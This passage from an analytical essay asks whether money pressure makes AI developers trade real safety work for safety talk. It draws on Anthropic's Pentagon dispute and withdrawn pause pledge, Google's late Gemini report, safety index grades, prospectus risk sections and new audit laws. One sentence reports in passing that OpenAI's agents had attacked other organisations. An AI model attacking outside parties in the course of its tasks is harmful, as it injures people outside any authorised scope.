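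The Pentagon carried out its threat, and Anthropic sued. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that executives told the court they expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from defence contracts. They said one partner had already switched to a rival's model, which removed more than $100 million in expected sales. The finance chief estimated the total loss in 2026 could reach several billion dollars and said the dispute would make fundraising more expensive.

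Anthropic had described the effects differently in public a few days earlier, when Amodei (2026) reassured readers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected". Yet according to the court filings, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Both accounts could be true, since a narrow legal restriction can still frighten customers it doesn't cover. But Anthropic had a reason to stress how narrow the restriction was when it addressed customers, and to stress the wider damage when it wanted a judge to intervene.

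A company with plenty of money can more easily afford to refuse a contract, so this case fits the idea that firms act when they have money to spare. But the same company withdrew its promise to pause in the same week, when its finances were no different. A long pause would probably have cost far more than losing the Pentagon's business, which may explain the difference. Anthropic also says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, although it presents that as a matter of national security.

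### A lapse by a profitable company

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Google and other developers had earlier promised governments that they would be open about such tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. About three weeks later, it published a short report, which some experts criticised for leaving out important details.

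A safety report costs very little compared with Google's profits, so a shortage of money can't explain the delay. Google was competing with OpenAI and others to release better models, and calling a widely available model experimental let it put off the report. This lapse shows that a developer can fall short on safety without losing money, but it doesn't show that losses have no effect on other companies.

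Applying the test to these cases gives the following results:

| Step | Delayed a product? | Lost revenue? | Bound the developer? | Let outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises computing power (2023) | No | No | No, the terms were too vague | No |
| Anthropic promises to pause (2023) | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Only until it changed the policy | Not by itself |
| Anthropic replaces the promise (2026) | No | No | Less than before | In some circumstances |
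| OpenAI slows training (2026) | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Yes | Probably | No | No, it relied on its own tests |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (2026) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google publishes its report late (2025) | No | No | No | Only after the release |

None of these steps firmly bound the developer. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and OpenAI can still release a similar model next year.

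### Do safety rankings follow the money?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and Zhipu a D. Anthropic and OpenAI were making heavy losses, while Meta, which shared the lowest grade among these six, was very profitable.

This is the opposite of what we'd expect if losses made developers careless, but six companies are too few for a statistical conclusion. Google and Meta were profitable and the other four were losing money. If the grades had nothing to do with profits, the two profitable companies would take the top two places by chance one time in 15, or about 7% of the time. So even if they had ranked highest, as the theory predicts, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

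The companies also differ in many other ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they cared about safety, and Meta has often released models that anyone can download. The index also shares a problem with ESG ratings. Developers earn credit for publishing policies and information as well as for what they do, so one that needs to impress investors might get a better grade by publishing more.

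Comparing each developer with itself over time would remove some of these differences. But a developer's revenue, its models' abilities and the laws it faces have all changed quickly and at the same time, so it would still be hard to isolate the effect of money.

### Rivals and governments

Kim and Lyon found that growing utilities exaggerated their environmental progress, probably because they needed official permits to expand. AI developers are growing much faster, and even rich ones have a reason to look safe, because they need governments to buy their products, approve data centres and refrain from restricting their models.

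The timing of several announcements fits this explanation. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with action in the Senate unless they slowed down, and that OpenAI announced its August slowdown little more than a week later. The day before developers signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause when the federal government was showing little interest in AI safety, so the promise was earning it less goodwill from officials.

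But OpenAI had better reasons to act than a senator's threat. Its agents had just attacked other organisations, and it had to decide about GPT-6.1 Astra then because the launch was days or weeks away. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit the explanation, since Anthropic refused what officials were asking for.

Competition explains more of the cases than the need for money does. Anthropic's executive gave it as the reason for dropping the promise to pause, and it is the likely reason for Google's late report. It affects developers whether or not they are short of money. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have gone further and suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulation, although OpenAI did so briefly in August.

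Slowing down would cost each developer much less if every developer did it, because rivals couldn't use the time to take its customers. In September OpenAI called for international standards on when to slow or stop development, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Such standards would also suit a company that is struggling to pay for its next round of computing. The proposal may still be sincere, but OpenAI gives up nothing until other developers and governments agree to it.

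### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Developers also warn that AI could be catastrophic. Critics usually say these warnings help sell AI by making the technology sound powerful and the company sound honest. The State of AI argues that, for five years, talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and set it apart from its competitors.

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to have helped it recruit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation. He resigned before the share sale and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

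City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's comments. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but stressed that current models posed little risk. His statement seems unlikely to be advertising, since a company would have little commercial reason to endorse a former employee's accusations in the weeks before a share sale.

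Sincere warnings can still help sell a product, so the marketing charge doesn't depend on anyone lying. Hubinger may believe every word, and a customer may still conclude that Anthropic's models must be remarkable. It is more useful to ask whether the company acts as if it believes the warnings, and the critics have a stronger case there.

On 18 November, the day of the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, from The Next Web, reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the withdrawn promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers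 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Before the share sale, Anthropic answered criticism by pointing to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It can also point to software it has used since May 2025 to block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Its broader defence is that if it stopped developing AI, less careful developers would get ahead.

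The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic may be safer than its rivals, as the AI Safety Index suggests, and still be unsafe by the standard of its own warnings. The argument about less careful rivals is hard to test, because any developer can use it to justify almost any decision to continue. It would be more convincing if Anthropic specified what evidence would make it stop, as the original promise was meant to do.

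### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public can be sued if its prospectus is false or misleading, so its statements there should be more reliable than its publicity. Anthropic's prospectus does contain far more bad news. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the prospectus's risk section is more than twice as long as SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

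Anthropic tells investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The first admission is at odds with a public campaign about strong safeguards, because a developer that is certain of its safeguards doesn't need to tell investors that they may fall behind.

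But the threat of a lawsuit also gives lawyers good reason to list every possible risk. Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving out a risk, but hardly anyone would sue it for mentioning one that never materialised. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words to describe its own risks, so a long list doesn't prove that a company is unusually dangerous or candid. The threat of being sued makes a prospectus good evidence against exaggerated claims of safety, but poor evidence of how likely the company thinks a disaster is.

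A prospectus is also written for shareholders, so an accident that hurt outsiders would belong there mainly because it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second document for the public.

Researchers could still compare these documents with what developers say in their publicity. If Anthropic described a safeguard as reliable on its website and as uncertain in its prospectus in the same month, the difference would show how far its publicity went beyond what its lawyers would accept. If OpenAI lists in 2027, it will have to publish a prospectus too, and researchers will be able to compare a developer that needs money badly with one that doesn't.

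### Audits and disclosure laws

New rules should soon make some safety claims easier to check. Most require developers to publish their safety plans or report accidents, and some also require outside audits:

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
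| White House agreement with six companies | By 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Rules similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year |

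The details of the California and New York laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and Reuters reports the White House deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to set out how they manage serious risks. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how the company meets the Californian and European rules.

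Incident reports could be especially useful because developers don't write them for publicity. Researchers used official penalties to see which Chinese companies hid their environmental offences. They could similarly compare the safety incidents that a developer reported to a state with those it mentioned in public. This would work only if developers reported honestly and the states let researchers see the reports.

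Audits are more direct, but their value depends on what the auditors check. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises very little can pass an audit easily. Developers may even have a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones before an audit. Auditors who depend on developers for their fees may also be reluctant to fail them.

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that small would hardly deter a developer from exaggerating, but losing a government contract or the trust of business customers might.

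OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors without waiting for the state laws. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes arrangements for four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. They include interviews with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing results. This is riskier for OpenAI than issuing another statement of principles, because the assessors may find something embarrassing. The value of the assessments will depend on how much of any such findings the assessors can publish.

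### How to test whether a shortage of money matters

The largest developers are too few for a statistical study, but hundreds of smaller AI companies depend on investors for cash. A researcher could look for investment funds that suffered large losses outside AI, for example on drug companies, and so had less money for their AI companies. Those AI companies would run short of money for reasons unrelated to their own safety. The researcher could then compare them with similar AI companies whose investors hadn't suffered such losses.

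The study would need to measure what companies do about safety separately from what they say about it. Measures of action could include how long a company tests each product before release and whether it pays outsiders to look for faults. To measure talk, readers who didn't know which companies had lost funding could count the safety claims in advertisements, blog posts and sales documents, and check which claims the company could support.

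Suppose average testing time falls from 30 days to 22 at the companies that lost funding, and from 30 to 28 at the others. The loss of funding has then cut testing by six days. If unsupported safety claims rise from four a month to seven at the first group, and from four to five at the second, the loss of funding has added two claims a month. To show that companies replaced testing with unsupported claims, the researcher would also have to find that claims rose most at the companies that cut testing most.

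The same data could help separate a shortage of money from the other explanations, because each one predicts a different response:

| What happens | If shortage matters | If booming demand matters | If official approval matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pull back, but demand stays the same | Less testing, and more talk if it attracts money | Little change | Little change |
| Demand jumps, and money stays easy to raise | Little change | Less testing, even at rich companies | More talk if growth requires permission |
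| Officials are about to award contracts or pass a law | Little change | Little change | More talk, and more testing if officials check |

Results from small companies might not apply to the largest developers, because small companies often build their products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and so do different safety work. To study the largest developers, a researcher could follow a few of them through the same events, such as OpenAI and Google during the months when OpenAI struggled to raise money. If OpenAI shortened its tests and made more safety claims while Google did neither, that would support the idea that the shortage of money was the reason, though a difference between two companies could easily have another cause.
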